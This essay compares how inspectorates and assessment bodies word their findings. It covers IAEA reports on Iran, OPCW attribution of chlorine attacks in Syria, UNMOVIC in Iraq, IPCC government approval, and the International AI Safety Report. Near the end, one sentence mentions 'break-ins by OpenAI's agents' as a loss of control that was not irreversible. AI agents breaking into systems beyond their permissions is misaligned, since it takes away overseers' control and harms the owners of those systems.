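Safeguards reports use different verbs for what inspectors measured and what the inspected country reported. In the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011), a November report on Iran, the agency "verified" that a pilot plant at Natanz had produced 73.7 kg of uranium gas enriched up to 20% by mid-September. It wrote that Iran "estimated" the plant had produced about 6 kg more over the next six weeks.

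The agency is just as careful when its measurements don't match an operator's declaration. At a laboratory in Iran, inspectors measured 19.8 kg less natural uranium than the 270.7 kg the operator had declared, a gap of about 7%. The agency called this a "discrepancy" rather than missing uranium, and said it was working with Iran to resolve it. A gap like this can come from a faulty measurement or from theft, and its size alone doesn't show which. The material had been under the agency's seal since 2003, which makes a recent theft unlikely.

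Each year the agency gives its conclusion on every state in one of a few standard sentences. The strongest, called the broader conclusion, is open only to states that have also accepted an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The table shows the 2024 results, as reported by the IAEA and in Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

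| Agreements in force | Conclusion for 2024 | States |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and additional protocol, evaluation finished | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 75 |
| Comprehensive agreement and additional protocol, evaluation still under way | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 61 |
| Comprehensive agreement only | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 31 |
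| NPT members with no comprehensive agreement in force | None | 3 |

The conclusions differ mainly in whether they include the word "declared". Inspectors can confirm that a state's declaration is correct by measuring the material it lists. To confirm that the declaration is complete, they have to rule out undeclared material, which takes more access and often years of evaluation. A state may therefore get the weaker conclusion because the agency has not finished its work, even if nobody suspects the state of cheating.

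In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency wrote that it could still verify that Iran had not diverted its declared nuclear material, but was "unable to provide credible assurance" that there was no undeclared material. The agency was stating the limits of its inspectors' knowledge, not accusing Iran of having a hidden programme.

### The 2011 annex on Iran's possible weapons work

An annex to the same report was worded quite differently. In it, the agency wrote that Iran had carried out activities "relevant to the development of a nuclear explosive device" under a structured programme until the end of 2003, and that some might still be going on. The agency named the institutes involved and Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the man it believed had run the programme.

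This evidence came mainly from more than a thousand pages of letters, reports, videos and engineering drawings that one member state had supplied, and little of it came from weighing uranium. The agency also used information from more than ten other states, satellite images, interviews and Iran's own statements. It judged the information "overall, credible" because it came from many sources and agreed on technical details, people and dates. Iran had answered the main documents in 2008 with a 117-page assessment that confirmed some names and places but dismissed the allegations as based on forgeries.

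The agency gave a single verdict, "overall, credible", on evidence of very uneven strength. It confirmed by three separate routes, including an interview with the man, that a foreign explosives expert had worked in Iran from about 1996 to 2002. It relied on one member state for the claim that Iran had set off a large hemispherical charge in 2003. The annex usually makes the source of such claims clear, so a careful reader can tell which have stronger support.

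The agency also explained why one of its judgements had changed. In May 2008 it could not show Iran any link between a project to obtain uranium and another to fit a new warhead to a missile. It later saw documents that connected the two. The 1267 Monitoring Team rarely explains why it has changed an attribution.

Where equipment had innocent uses, the agency described its concern instead of drawing a conclusion. It accepted that the fast detonators Iran had developed had non-nuclear uses, "albeit few", but noted that Iran had not explained why it needed them. Readers had to decide how much weight to give several such concerns together. The annex was thus a cautious threat assessment, in which the agency judged Iran's past intentions but gave no probability that Iran would build a bomb.

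### The report of May 2025 and the attacks that followed

In November 2024 the IAEA's 35-state Board of Governors asked for a "comprehensive and updated assessment" of whether Iran had possessed or used undeclared nuclear material, according to the agency's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Rafael Grossi, the Director General, delivered the assessment on 31 May 2025.

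The investigation started from man-made uranium particles that inspectors found at three undeclared locations they visited in 2019 and 2020: Turquzabad, Varamin and one the agency calls Marivan (IAEA, 2025). Iran had already cleared a fourth, Lavisan-Shian. Grossi said Iran had not given technically credible explanations for the particles (UN News, 2025).

The agency concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. It left out Marivan, where inspectors found particles, and included Lavisan-Shian, where Iran had cleared the ground. This is because a laboratory can identify a uranium particle, but the agency needs an account of what happened at a site to decide what the state should have declared.

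According to Iran International's *Iran announces nuclear countermeasures after IAEA non-compliance resolution*, the agency said these sites were part of an "undeclared, structured program" that lasted until the early 2000s. The agency could not determine whether the material had been used up, mixed with declared stocks or kept outside safeguards. Its report is compatible with two readings. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* (2025) found clear evidence of past violations in the report but none of a current illicit programme. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (2025) stressed the report's new details on how the work at the four sites related to nuclear weapons.

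Iran objected in writing on 3 June. It blamed sabotage for the contamination at the sites, and said that the report included irrelevant material, which was at odds with the agency's impartiality. Its example was uranium enriched to 60%, which inspectors were monitoring and which, as Iran correctly said, the NPT does not in itself prohibit. But the Board had asked for an assessment based on all available information, and Grossi told the Board that the agency could not ignore more than 400 kg of highly enriched uranium, given what it might mean for the spread of weapons. Iran wanted the report to cover only breaches, while the Board and Grossi also wanted it to assess how dangerous the situation was.

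On 12 June the Board adopted a resolution finding that Iran had not complied with its safeguards obligations. It had made a similar finding on 24 September 2005, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*. On 13 June Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities, and on 22 June the United States, a member of the Board, bombed three of them. The agency stopped its inspections and by the end of the month had decided to withdraw all its inspectors (IAEA, 2026).

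Iranian critics then moved from questioning the agency's impartiality to questioning whether its information was safe. In December 2025 Iran Daily published an argument that whatever inspectors learned at the damaged sites would go to the Board, then to governments, and then to "our enemy", who could use it in future attacks. That route exists, because a country that attacked the sites sat on the Board. But this does not show that inspectors' data helped anyone choose targets in June, and the report's main findings concerned work that had ended two decades earlier.

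Grossi, the IAEA chief, had not presented the findings as a case for war. Before the attacks, he told the Board that "the only way forward goes through a diplomatic solution". On 13 June he reminded it of resolutions by the agency's member states against armed attacks on nuclear facilities. Neither statement solves the problem that Iran raised, because an inspectorate that reports to governments cannot control what they do with its reports.

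Because of the attacks and the loss of access, the agency could no longer draw even its weaker routine conclusion, that nobody had diverted declared material. In January 2026, it warned Iran that it could not conclude this without declarations and access (IAEA, 2026). It had still been able to verify this in 2011, when relations were already poor. Iran replied that aggression and continuing threats had made normal safeguards legally untenable. A month later, PBS News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026) reported that inspectors still had no access to the bombed facilities and could not tell whether Iran had stopped enriching uranium.

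### Chemical attacks without a culprit

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty banning such weapons, sent a Fact-Finding Mission to establish whether anyone had used them in Syria. Governments did not give the mission a mandate to say who was responsible.

This restriction affected even the grammar of the mission's findings. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2235 (2015)* records that the mission was highly confident that chlorine "has been used repeatedly and systematically as a weapon". The wording is passive and omits who used the chlorine, because the mission could not name a culprit. Readers could sometimes infer who was responsible, since the rebels had no manned aircraft and witnesses described helicopters, but the mission could not state that conclusion.

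In August 2015 the Security Council used the same resolution to set up the Joint Investigative Mechanism, an inquiry run by the UN and the OPCW. Its job was to identify "to the greatest extent feasible" the people, groups or governments behind attacks that the mission had confirmed or thought likely. The Council gave it one year, which could be extended, and required Syria to grant it full access.

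The joint inquiry attributed six attacks. According to the OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), the inquiry found "sufficient information" that Syria's armed forces had carried out three attacks in 2014 and 2015, and held the Syrian state responsible for using the nerve agent sarin at Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017. It attributed the other two to Islamic State. Although the inquiry had blamed both sides, it closed in 2017 after Russia vetoed several resolutions to renew it (The Moscow Times, 2018).

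### A majority vote restores the power to name

No country has a veto at the OPCW, so supporters of attribution took the question there. Ahmet Üzümcü, then its Director-General, had called the lack of attribution a "major gap", according to Arms Control Today's *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*. On 27 June 2018 the treaty's members adopted a British proposal for the OPCW's own staff to identify those responsible for attacks in Syria.

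The OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018) records 82 votes for the proposal and 24 against. Members had first rejected five amendments, none of which won more than 23 votes. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that 26 states abstained. The proposal needed two-thirds of the votes, not counting abstentions, and won 77%. If abstentions had counted, it would have won only 62% and failed.

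Russia voted against it and rejected the result. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Russia's Position on Entrusting the OPCW with Attributive Functions* (2018) argued that the new powers would politicise the OPCW, and that the organisation had no right to evaluate the work of a joint inquiry it had not set up. The second complaint is about who may interpret a finding, not whether the finding is true.

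The OPCW then created the Investigation and Identification Team (IIT). The OPCW's *Work of the Investigation and Identification Team* (2019) says that the team works under the Director-General and may not take instructions from any government. Its members and supporting staff came from 13 countries, none of them a permanent member of the Security Council, whereas the DPRK Panel always had an expert from each of the five permanent members.

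Naming a perpetrator takes much longer than confirming that someone used a chemical. The team had at least 33 confirmed or likely attacks to consider and chose nine to start with. By January 2026 it had published five reports covering seven incidents.

### From a damaged cylinder to a named military unit

The fifth report, by the OPCW (2026), covers a chlorine attack at Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016, in which 35 named people were injured and nobody died. It shows, step by step, how the team traced the attack from a battered yellow gas cylinder to a particular part of the Syrian forces.

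Chemists first established that the cylinder had contained chlorine gas, the only explanation for the way its brass valve had lost zinc. Photographs taken about 15 hours after the attack showed the metal still red-brown, a colour that corrosion soon covers. This ruled out the possibility that someone had brought an older cylinder to the valley to stage an attack.

A ballistics expert then calculated from the damage that the cylinder had hit the ground almost vertically at 120 metres per second. The valley's sides were only 20 to 30 metres high. Without air resistance, an object that falls 30 metres reaches about 24 metres per second, and it would need to fall more than 730 metres to reach 120, so nobody could have thrown the cylinder from the ridge.

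More than 40,000 computer simulations left three possibilities: a slow helicopter, a fast helicopter or a low-flying aeroplane. Twenty witnesses had seen or heard a helicopter, and an aeroplane would have had to fly a route that none of them described. The team examined 13 airbases within range. The opposition held six, and one was too close to the front line. Satellite images showed the right type of helicopter at four of the other six. Flight experts, witnesses and other evidence pointed to Hama Airbase, where the air force had assigned several helicopters to an elite unit called the Tiger Forces.

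The team concluded that there were "reasonable grounds to believe" that a Syrian air force helicopter under the control of the Tiger Forces had dropped the cylinder. This standard is lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt. The team applied it to the whole account and did not give a separate level of confidence for each step, although the chemical evidence seems stronger than the evidence identifying the airbase. The team said it could not establish the chain of command for the order and had no information that any other state was involved, although Russian forces were fighting nearby.

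The team had lacked access for most of its existence. The treaty obliges members to cooperate, but the government of Bashar al-Assad refused, and the team could not compel anyone. It gained full access only after Assad fled in December 2024. Its earlier reports used the same standard. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack* notes that the team found "reasonable grounds" in the Douma case without cooperation from Syria or Russia. In the Kafr Zeita case, the OPCW had held the cylinder since April 2017. When investigating a past attack, holding physical evidence can matter more than visiting the site.

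### Borrowed inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range above 150 km. The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check that Iraq had complied, and assigned nuclear inspections to the IAEA.

UNSCOM relied heavily on secondment, in which a government lends an employee to an international body and usually keeps paying them. This gave it quick access to weapons specialists, most of whom worked for governments anyway. But many inspectors therefore owed their careers to states with a strong interest in Iraq's military secrets, and intelligence services used UNSCOM to collect information for their own purposes. When this became known, it lent support to Iraq's complaint that the inspectors were spies, even though UNSCOM had been right about important matters. By 1995, for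 example, it had gathered overwhelming evidence of a biological weapons programme that Iraq had denied having.

Inspections stopped in December 1998. A year later the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), whose inspectors were UN employees. The OPCW made a similar choice for the IIT.

An inspection body that employs its inspectors directly removes one route by which information can leak to a government, but it still needs governments' intelligence. UNMOVIC received tips from several states, including satellite images, intercepted communications and defectors' accounts. Its staff could assess them without worrying about an employer at home, but they often couldn't question the sources.

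### Twenty-nine clusters of open questions

UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (6 March 2003) set out what the inspectors still did not know about Iraq's weapons. UNMOVIC grouped about 100 issues into 29 "clusters". For each cluster, it gave the background, including Iraq's statements and UNSCOM's earlier findings, then its own assessment, and then what Iraq could do to settle the matter. The last part was meant to protect Iraq from inspectors who kept demanding more proof.

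Inspectors called a few issues unresolved because the evidence contradicted Iraq's account, and others because Iraq had not provided enough evidence. This label did not mean they were alleging that Iraq had a weapon. Iraq said it had secretly destroyed many weapons in the summer of 1991 and then most of the documents. If so, it had also destroyed much of the proof. UNMOVIC nevertheless wrote that "the onus is clearly on Iraq" to show that its declarations were complete, so missing evidence counted against Iraq whatever the reason.

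Several governments had provided intelligence about biological weapons factories mounted on trucks. UNMOVIC called the reports "reasonably consistent" but added that it had no direct access to the people who made them. It had searched for underground plants, in some places with ground-penetrating radar, and found none of special interest, but it did "not dismiss the possibility" that they existed. On page 15 of 173, it wrote that inspections had so far detected no banned chemical or biological activity since 1998.

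The IAEA was inspecting the same country in the same months and reported "no evidence or plausible indication of the revival of a nuclear weapons programme". It could be more direct than UNMOVIC because it had no unresolved disarmament issues from before 1998, while UNMOVIC had inherited a long list from UNSCOM. The formats also differed, as the IAEA answered the question most governments were asking, whereas UNMOVIC organised its document around what remained unknown.

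The United States and its allies invaded Iraq two weeks after UNMOVIC completed its document, and their searches found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. UNMOVIC had not claimed that there were any, but a reader who saw only the document's title and 29 headings could easily have thought it had.

### Who decides what a finding means?

The five-question test shows how differently these inspectors wrote, even though all of them had some right to enter sites.

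| Question | IAEA annex on Iran, 2011 | IIT on Kafr Zeita, 2026 | UNMOVIC, March 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the report name particular acts and actors? | Yes, including institutes and the head of the programme | Yes, down to the military unit, with officers' names removed | Yes for the years before 1998; mostly unconfirmed tips after that |
| Does it estimate with stated uncertainty? | One phrase for all the evidence | One standard of proof for the whole account | No |
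| Does it judge capability or intent? | Both | Hardly; it reconstructs a past attack | Capability, such as how fast Iraq could have built a new plant |
| Does it look ahead? | No | No | Hardly |
| Does it compare the finding with a threshold? | No | No, though it applies the ban on chemical weapons | Yes, for missiles |

The missile limit gave UNMOVIC unusual authority. Iraq had tested a missile called the Al Samoud 2 to 183 km, and a panel of outside experts concluded in February 2003 that the model then in service could exceed the permitted 150 km. UNMOVIC told Iraq that the missile was banned and had to be destroyed, and Iraq began destroying it on 1 March. UNMOVIC did not need another vote by governments, because the Security Council had set the limit twelve years earlier. It still had to use judgement about another missile, which had flown 161 km in tests, and it wanted more technical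 information before ruling on it.

Without such a number, the inspectors' findings go to a political body. The IIT may establish facts, but only the OPCW's member states may make a final finding that a state has broken the treaty. The team's first report covered particular attacks. According to HSToday, the OPCW's Executive Council then voted for the wider conclusion that Syria had failed to declare and destroy all its chemical weapons.

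Directors also have some say in whether and how findings are presented. In September 2011 the IAEA's Director General, Yukiya Amano, told the Board that he hoped to set out the basis for the agency's concerns about Iran, and the annex appeared two months later. In 2024 the Board asked for the assessment, so Grossi had less choice about whether to write one. He could still decide how to present it, and he told the Board that he could not call Iran's programme peaceful and that he wanted a diplomatic solution. The Board then decided on the legal finding.

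In Iraq, UNMOVIC was due to select the most important tasks from its clusters and submit a work programme to the Security Council for approval. The invasion began before the Council had approved the programme.

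## What happens to a scientific assessment when governments approve its text?

Weapons inspectors write their own reports, and governments then argue about what the findings mean. In climate science, governments also approve the wording, sentence by sentence, through the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies set up in 1988 to assess published research. The IPCC inspired the *International AI Safety Report*, as Bengio explains in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, but governments have no vote on the AI report's text.

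### How the IPCC arrives at an agreed summary

Governments take part in an IPCC report before drafting begins. According to De Pryck's *Governmental Approval*, they decide whether to produce the report, send representatives to a scoping meeting with academics and observers, and then approve an outline of chapter titles and topics. Oil-producing countries have sometimes opposed the term "fossil fuel" even at this stage. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the IPCC's bureau, a group of experts whom the governments elect, chooses among them.

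The authors draft the chapters on their own. Outside experts review the first draft, and experts and governments review the second. Governments then comment once more on the summary for policymakers, which condenses more than 1,000 pages into about 30. Ministers, negotiators and journalists mostly read this summary.

Governments approve the summary by consensus at a meeting that lasts about a week. Each sentence appears on a screen, delegates object or propose changes, and the authors judge whether the changed sentence still fits the chapters. The chair sends hard cases to smaller groups, which can argue for days. A sentence passes when nobody asks to speak against it. If delegates can't agree, they can record the dissent in a footnote or in the minutes, or delete the passage. The IPCC (2024) calls this process "approval". Governments only "accept" the chapters as a whole and cannot rewrite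 them.

A minority of governments make most of the interventions. According to *The Politics of Approval*, a study based on interviews, observation and meeting records, about 100 governments attend the meetings but only around 30 regularly take part. At the three working-group meetings of 2021 and 2022, the EU and its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States made 59% of the recorded interventions. Most countries that have attended the meetings on the IPCC's overall synthesis sent one delegate on average, and one person cannot attend two small groups at the same time.

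The authors come from an even narrower group. About a third of the people who drafted the summaries in the last two rounds came from Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Scientists from rich countries write most of the text, so approval gives developing countries some influence over it.

### The figures that governments removed in 2014

In April 2014, delegates from 107 countries met in Berlin to approve the summary on mitigation (limiting greenhouse gas emissions). Its authors had received more than 38,000 comments on their drafts, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014). Delegates argued over one major issue and over small points, such as whether readers would understand the phrase "global commons".

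The large dispute was over figures that grouped countries by income. According to RealClimate (2014), a blog by climate scientists, the figures showed that emissions had risen over the previous decade in upper-middle-income countries, including China and Brazil, and had stagnated in high-income countries such as Germany. Governments were then negotiating what became the Paris Agreement. The earlier Kyoto Protocol had set emissions targets only for developed countries, and many developing countries wanted to keep that division. The Third Pole's *IPCC author slams report, especially summary* cites press reports that these developing countries feared the figures would help industrialised countries reopen the question of who should bear the burden.

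Rich countries also wanted text deleted. *The Politics of Approval* reproduces a written request, consistent with their position, to drop a statement that emissions per person were "markedly higher" in developed countries.

A small group could not agree after meeting over three days, so governments deleted the figures and the accompanying text. Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, counted three figures and ten panels deleted, while *The Politics of Approval* reports four figures. A section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233.

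The figures stayed in the chapters and in the longer Technical Summary, where governments could not change or remove them, and some of the authors published them again in the journal *Science*. But the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank that compared the approved text with a leaked draft, noted that the approved summary is the most visible part of the report. IPCC authors assume that hardly anyone except reviewers, colleagues and students reads a whole chapter.

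### What the studies measured

In the most thorough study of approval, Mach and colleagues compared the drafts sent to governments with the final texts for eight summaries from the IPCC's fourth and fifth rounds of assessment. All eight grew, by 17% to 53%. The two summaries with the most contentious meetings, including the Berlin summary, had the most text deleted relative to the text added. Some summaries became easier to read and others harder.

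The researchers then classified all 886 revisions to one summary, on the impacts of climate change. The summary's authors made 598 of them before the meeting, after governments sent written comments, mainly to improve clarity, scientific rigour and explanation. The 288 revisions made at the meeting more often added policy-relevant points and examples or shifted the emphasis. On this evidence, governments usually lengthen a summary and make deep cuts mainly where a finding affects a negotiation.

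This result calls for caution because the researchers were judging a process they had helped to run. One of them, Chris Field, had co-chaired the working group whose summary they classified, and Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* quotes him calling the approval process "a little jewel". Their involvement also made the classification possible, because they knew the reasons for each revision.

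Word counts also don't show when a longer sentence makes a weaker claim. At the 2022 meeting on mitigation, Saudi Arabia asked seven times for the word "unabated" in sentences about cutting emissions, which would limit those sentences to emissions that no technology captures. The meeting's summary grew from 31 pages to 53.

The comparison also begins with the draft that governments receive, so counting later revisions would miss any point that authors had already left out because they expected governments to object. De Pryck describes such self-censorship as a possible effect of government review.

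| Study | What it compared | What it can show about approval |
|---|---|---|
| Mach and colleagues | Drafts and final texts of eight summaries, and the purpose of each revision in one | Changes in length, figures and readability, but not whether claims became weaker |
| Center for American Progress | A leaked draft and the approved text of the 2014 mitigation summary | What governments removed in one case |
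| *The Politics of Approval* | Interviews, observation and records of who spoke | Which governments intervene and why, but not their total effect on the text |

Findings sometimes survive governments' objections. In 2013 China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the finding behind the "carbon budget", the total carbon dioxide that people can emit before the world warms by a given amount. According to *Changing climate change*, a history of the concept, the authors knew from review comments and rumours to expect objections, and prepared their chapter sentence by sentence to withstand them. The finding was reportedly the last part of the summary that governments approved. Mach and colleagues found that the passage on cumulative emissions grew from 145 words to 275.

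### Would scientists understate the danger anyway?

In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued that scientists tend towards "erring on the side of least drama" because their profession values restraint and moderation, and so demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. Their argument is a reason to doubt that scientists would write more bluntly without government approval, as critics of approval often assume.

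They tested the idea by collecting earlier studies that compared IPCC projections with later observations. In 2001, for example, the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 mm a year on average, but it rose by 3.3 mm a year between 1993 and 2006. No IPCC projection had yet allowed for the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release, although frozen ground holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere. Global temperature, however, had stayed in the upper part of the projected range.

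Brysse and colleagues reported exceptions to the pattern, such as the IPCC's first assessment, in 1990, which projected more warming than followed. They also acknowledged having only a few cases. Several of the studies they cited relied on much the same data, so the agreement among those studies is weaker evidence than it seems.

RealClimate (2019) disputed the explanation. It argued that cases such as the ice sheets show that scientists prefer quantities they can calculate to risks they can only describe. Nobody could model the rapid break-up of an ice sheet well, so it contributed little to the numbers. If so, reports should give unquantified risks a proper place, and telling scientists to be bolder would do little. In Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*, the climate researcher Alexis Berg objected more generally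 that projections have been broadly consistent since at least the 1980s. However, Berg was responding to a newspaper article that made a much stronger claim than Brysse and colleagues did, and consistent projections can all be somewhat too low.

None of this research isolates the effect of governments. Brysse and colleagues compared published projections with observed changes in the weather and the sea, not drafts with approved texts, and they proposed that the culture of science causes the understatement. If they are right, an assessment could understate a danger even without government involvement.

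Some governments try to weaken the authors' wording, and others defend it. In 2007, China and Saudi Arabia tried to soften the statement that greenhouse gases had "very likely" caused most of the recent warming, but the published summary kept those words. In the latest round, three small Caribbean states made 6% of the recorded interventions and often supported the authors.

### Does approval make governments own the findings?

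The case for approval is that a government cannot easily dismiss a text it has agreed to. Rajendra Pachauri, then chair of the IPCC, told a UN summit in 2009 that all the world's governments had approved its latest report and "therefore have full ownership of its contents". MeteoSwiss, Switzerland's weather service, similarly says that member states officially recognise the IPCC's scientific statements by approving the text. It adds that governments may change the wording only if the underlying report supports the new version.

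This protection is real because the authors can refuse a change that contradicts their chapters. They also have some bargaining power. When governments came close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice in 2014, the authors threatened to resign, and the delegates became more cooperative. But nobody can force governments to keep a true sentence they dislike. In Berlin, governments removed accurate figures without adding any false statements.

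The evidence that approving a report makes governments take ownership of its findings is mixed. In 2018 governments approved a special report on warming of 1.5°C, but the United States had the minutes record that its approval "should not be understood as U.S. endorsement" of all the findings. At the UN climate conference that December, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia refused even to "welcome" the report. But campaigners have used approved summaries as evidence in court, where it helps that the government they are suing agreed to the text. The claim that approval changes what governments later do rests mainly on participants' accounts. Mach and colleagues measured revisions to the text, not governments' later actions.

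Approval also takes time. Oweke notes for the Council on Foreign Relations that an IPCC cycle lasts six to seven years, and that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. Governments meeting in Hangzhou in early 2025 agreed on outlines for the next three reports but not on when to publish them, according to CarbonCopy's *Between urgency and inclusion*. Merner, who attended for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, also saw delegates weaken scientific language there (*Delays and Disagreements*, 2025).

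Such a schedule would be far too slow for frontier AI. Even at the slower of the rates the UN AI Panel cites, the length of software tasks that AI can complete would double about ten times in six years.

### An assessment whose chair controls the text

Thirty countries, the EU and the UN commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* at the Bletchley Park summit. The first full edition came out in January 2025 with support from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Mila, *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety*, 2025). Bengio founded Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec.

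The International AI Safety Report is drafted and reviewed much like an IPCC report, but governments do not approve its text. For the 2026 edition, more than 30 writers drafted the text and sent early versions to specialists, then sent a full draft to an advisory panel nominated by governments and international organisations, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from industry and civil society. The panel's role was "technical feedback only", according to Bengio and colleagues. The writers used the feedback "where appropriate" and jointly had full discretion over the content, while Bengio, as chair, had ultimate responsibility for it. The UN AI Panel has no government approval stage either.

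The British and Indian ministers responsible for AI each wrote a foreword, where they could speak for their governments. India's minister called for fair access to computing power and data. The writers could not have done so themselves, because the report excludes specific policy recommendations. In an IPCC meeting, a government that wanted something similar would have tried to put it into the summary.

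This design protects the text from a hostile government but makes it depend on a few people and one host. The 2026 edition lists a secretariat of fourteen, nine from Britain's AISI and five from Mila, and the British government holds the copyright. AISI tests frontier models itself, so it works in the field that the report assesses. Bengio and colleagues disclose AISI's role, and there is no sign that the British government changed any finding. But a cut in its support could damage the report more than a veto at an IPCC meeting would damage a summary. The industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which were commenting on an assessment of their own products, but they too had no power to delete anything.

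Bengio has begun to see the rule against recommendations as too strict. At a session in New Delhi in February 2026, he suggested that scientists could also set out policy options and their likely consequences without choosing one, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). The 2014 dispute in Berlin suggests why this would be difficult if governments had to approve the text. Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the working group, said afterwards that the real challenge was the "entanglements of facts and values", according to the Potsdam Institute's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments*.

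A yearly report still proved too slow for AI, so the writers issued two shorter "Key Updates" between the first and second editions of the *International AI Safety Report*. The first, on capabilities and their implications for risk, is dated 15 October 2025. The writers could hardly have issued these updates if delegates from a hundred countries had needed a week to agree on each one.

### How the 2026 edition expresses doubt

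The second edition, published in February 2026, covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them. Bengio and colleagues narrowed its scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright. Each section lists what has changed since the previous year and where evidence is missing.

The writers usually separate what experiments have shown from what has happened in the real world. On manipulation, for example, they report that in experiments AI-written text can change people's beliefs as effectively as human-written text, but that real-world use of AI for manipulation is not yet widespread. On cyberattacks, they cite a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and say that criminals and state-associated attackers already use AI. They leave open whether attackers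 or defenders will gain more.

When experts disagree, Bengio and colleagues describe the positions without saying how many experts hold each one. For example, they report that some economists expect new jobs to make up for those that AI eliminates, while others expect large falls in employment and wages. They also cite early evidence that showed no effect on overall employment but some decline in demand for junior workers in exposed occupations such as writing.

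The AI report describes uncertainty less precisely than the IPCC does. IPCC authors use a fixed scale of confidence, from very low to very high, and a scale of likelihood on which "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. The AI report's executive summary has no such scale, so when Bengio and colleagues write that AI will "likely" automate a wide range of cognitive tasks, readers have to guess the probability. However, the report's forecasts and scenarios include some discussion of dangers that nobody can yet measure, the kind that RealClimate thought climate scientists had neglected.

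| Question | IPCC mitigation summary, 2014 | *International AI Safety Report*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the report name particular acts and actors? | No; governments removed even the income groups | Some models and developers, but no company or state in the executive summary |
| Does it estimate with stated uncertainty? | Yes, on defined scales | In its forecasts; elsewhere mostly undefined words |
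| Does it judge capability or intent? | No; it assesses emissions and ways to cut them | Capability throughout, intent rarely |
| Does it look ahead? | Yes, through scenarios to 2100 | Yes, through scenarios and forecasts to 2030 |
| Does it compare the finding with a threshold? | Yes, with limits on warming such as 2°C | No shared one; it describes companies' own safety frameworks |

The difference in the last row is more political than scientific. Governments had agreed on a limit to warming, so IPCC authors could report what staying below it would require. Governments had not agreed on a comparable limit for AI.

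Even a report produced quickly soon goes out of date in this field. Bengio and colleagues used evidence published before December 2025 and wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause an irreversible loss of control. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents began three months after publication. They did not prove the report wrong, because the loss of control was not irreversible, but a minister who read that sentence in August would have had a poor idea of what agents could already do.

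### Who backed it

The 2026 edition lists 29 countries that nominated members of the advisory panel, along with the EU, the OECD and the UN. The countries include China, France, Germany, India, Japan, Saudi Arabia and the United Kingdom, but not the United States, whose Department of Commerce was named in the 2025 edition. Bengio confirmed that the US government had commented on earlier drafts but declined to put its name to the final version.

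The US government gave no public reason. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) recounts that the government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opposed AI governance frameworks created by international bodies. But a report without recommendations creates no such framework, so the policy is at most a partial explanation. The administration was also withdrawing from several international bodies at the time, and may not have wanted its name on another international document.

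Backing the report commits a government to much less than approving an IPCC text does. Governments that nominated panel members did not thereby agree to any of its sentences, and the report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. China could therefore reject a finding without contradicting itself. The arrangement also limited US influence over the text. Under the IPCC's rules, a US objection would have led to new wording, a recorded dissent or a deletion. With this report, the United States could withhold its name, and the writers published the text they had written.

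## What may the UN's scientific panel on AI do, and what has it published?

The UN AI Panel's mandate is resolution 79/325, which the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus in August 2025. All 193 UN members sit in the Assembly, and none has a veto there. By late November 2026, the Panel had published a preliminary report and two thematic briefs, which are shorter papers, each on a single subject. One brief comes close to a threat assessment.

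### What resolution 79/325 allows

The four-page resolution also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting where governments, companies and others discuss AI and hear the Panel's report. The table summarises the clauses on the Panel in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Members | 40 people, serving in a personal capacity for three years |
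| Selection | An open call with published criteria; the Secretary-General recommends a list and the Assembly appoints the members |
| Limits on membership | At most two people of the same nationality or affiliation, and no UN employees |
| Interests | Candidates disclose financial, professional and personal interests, and members continue to do so |
| Leadership | Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three vice-chairs |
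| Output | One "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, with thematic briefs "as it deems necessary" |
| Scope | Non-military only |
| Audience | The Global Dialogue; the co-chairs also brief the Assembly up to twice a year |
| Support | UN staff, "within existing resources and mandates" |
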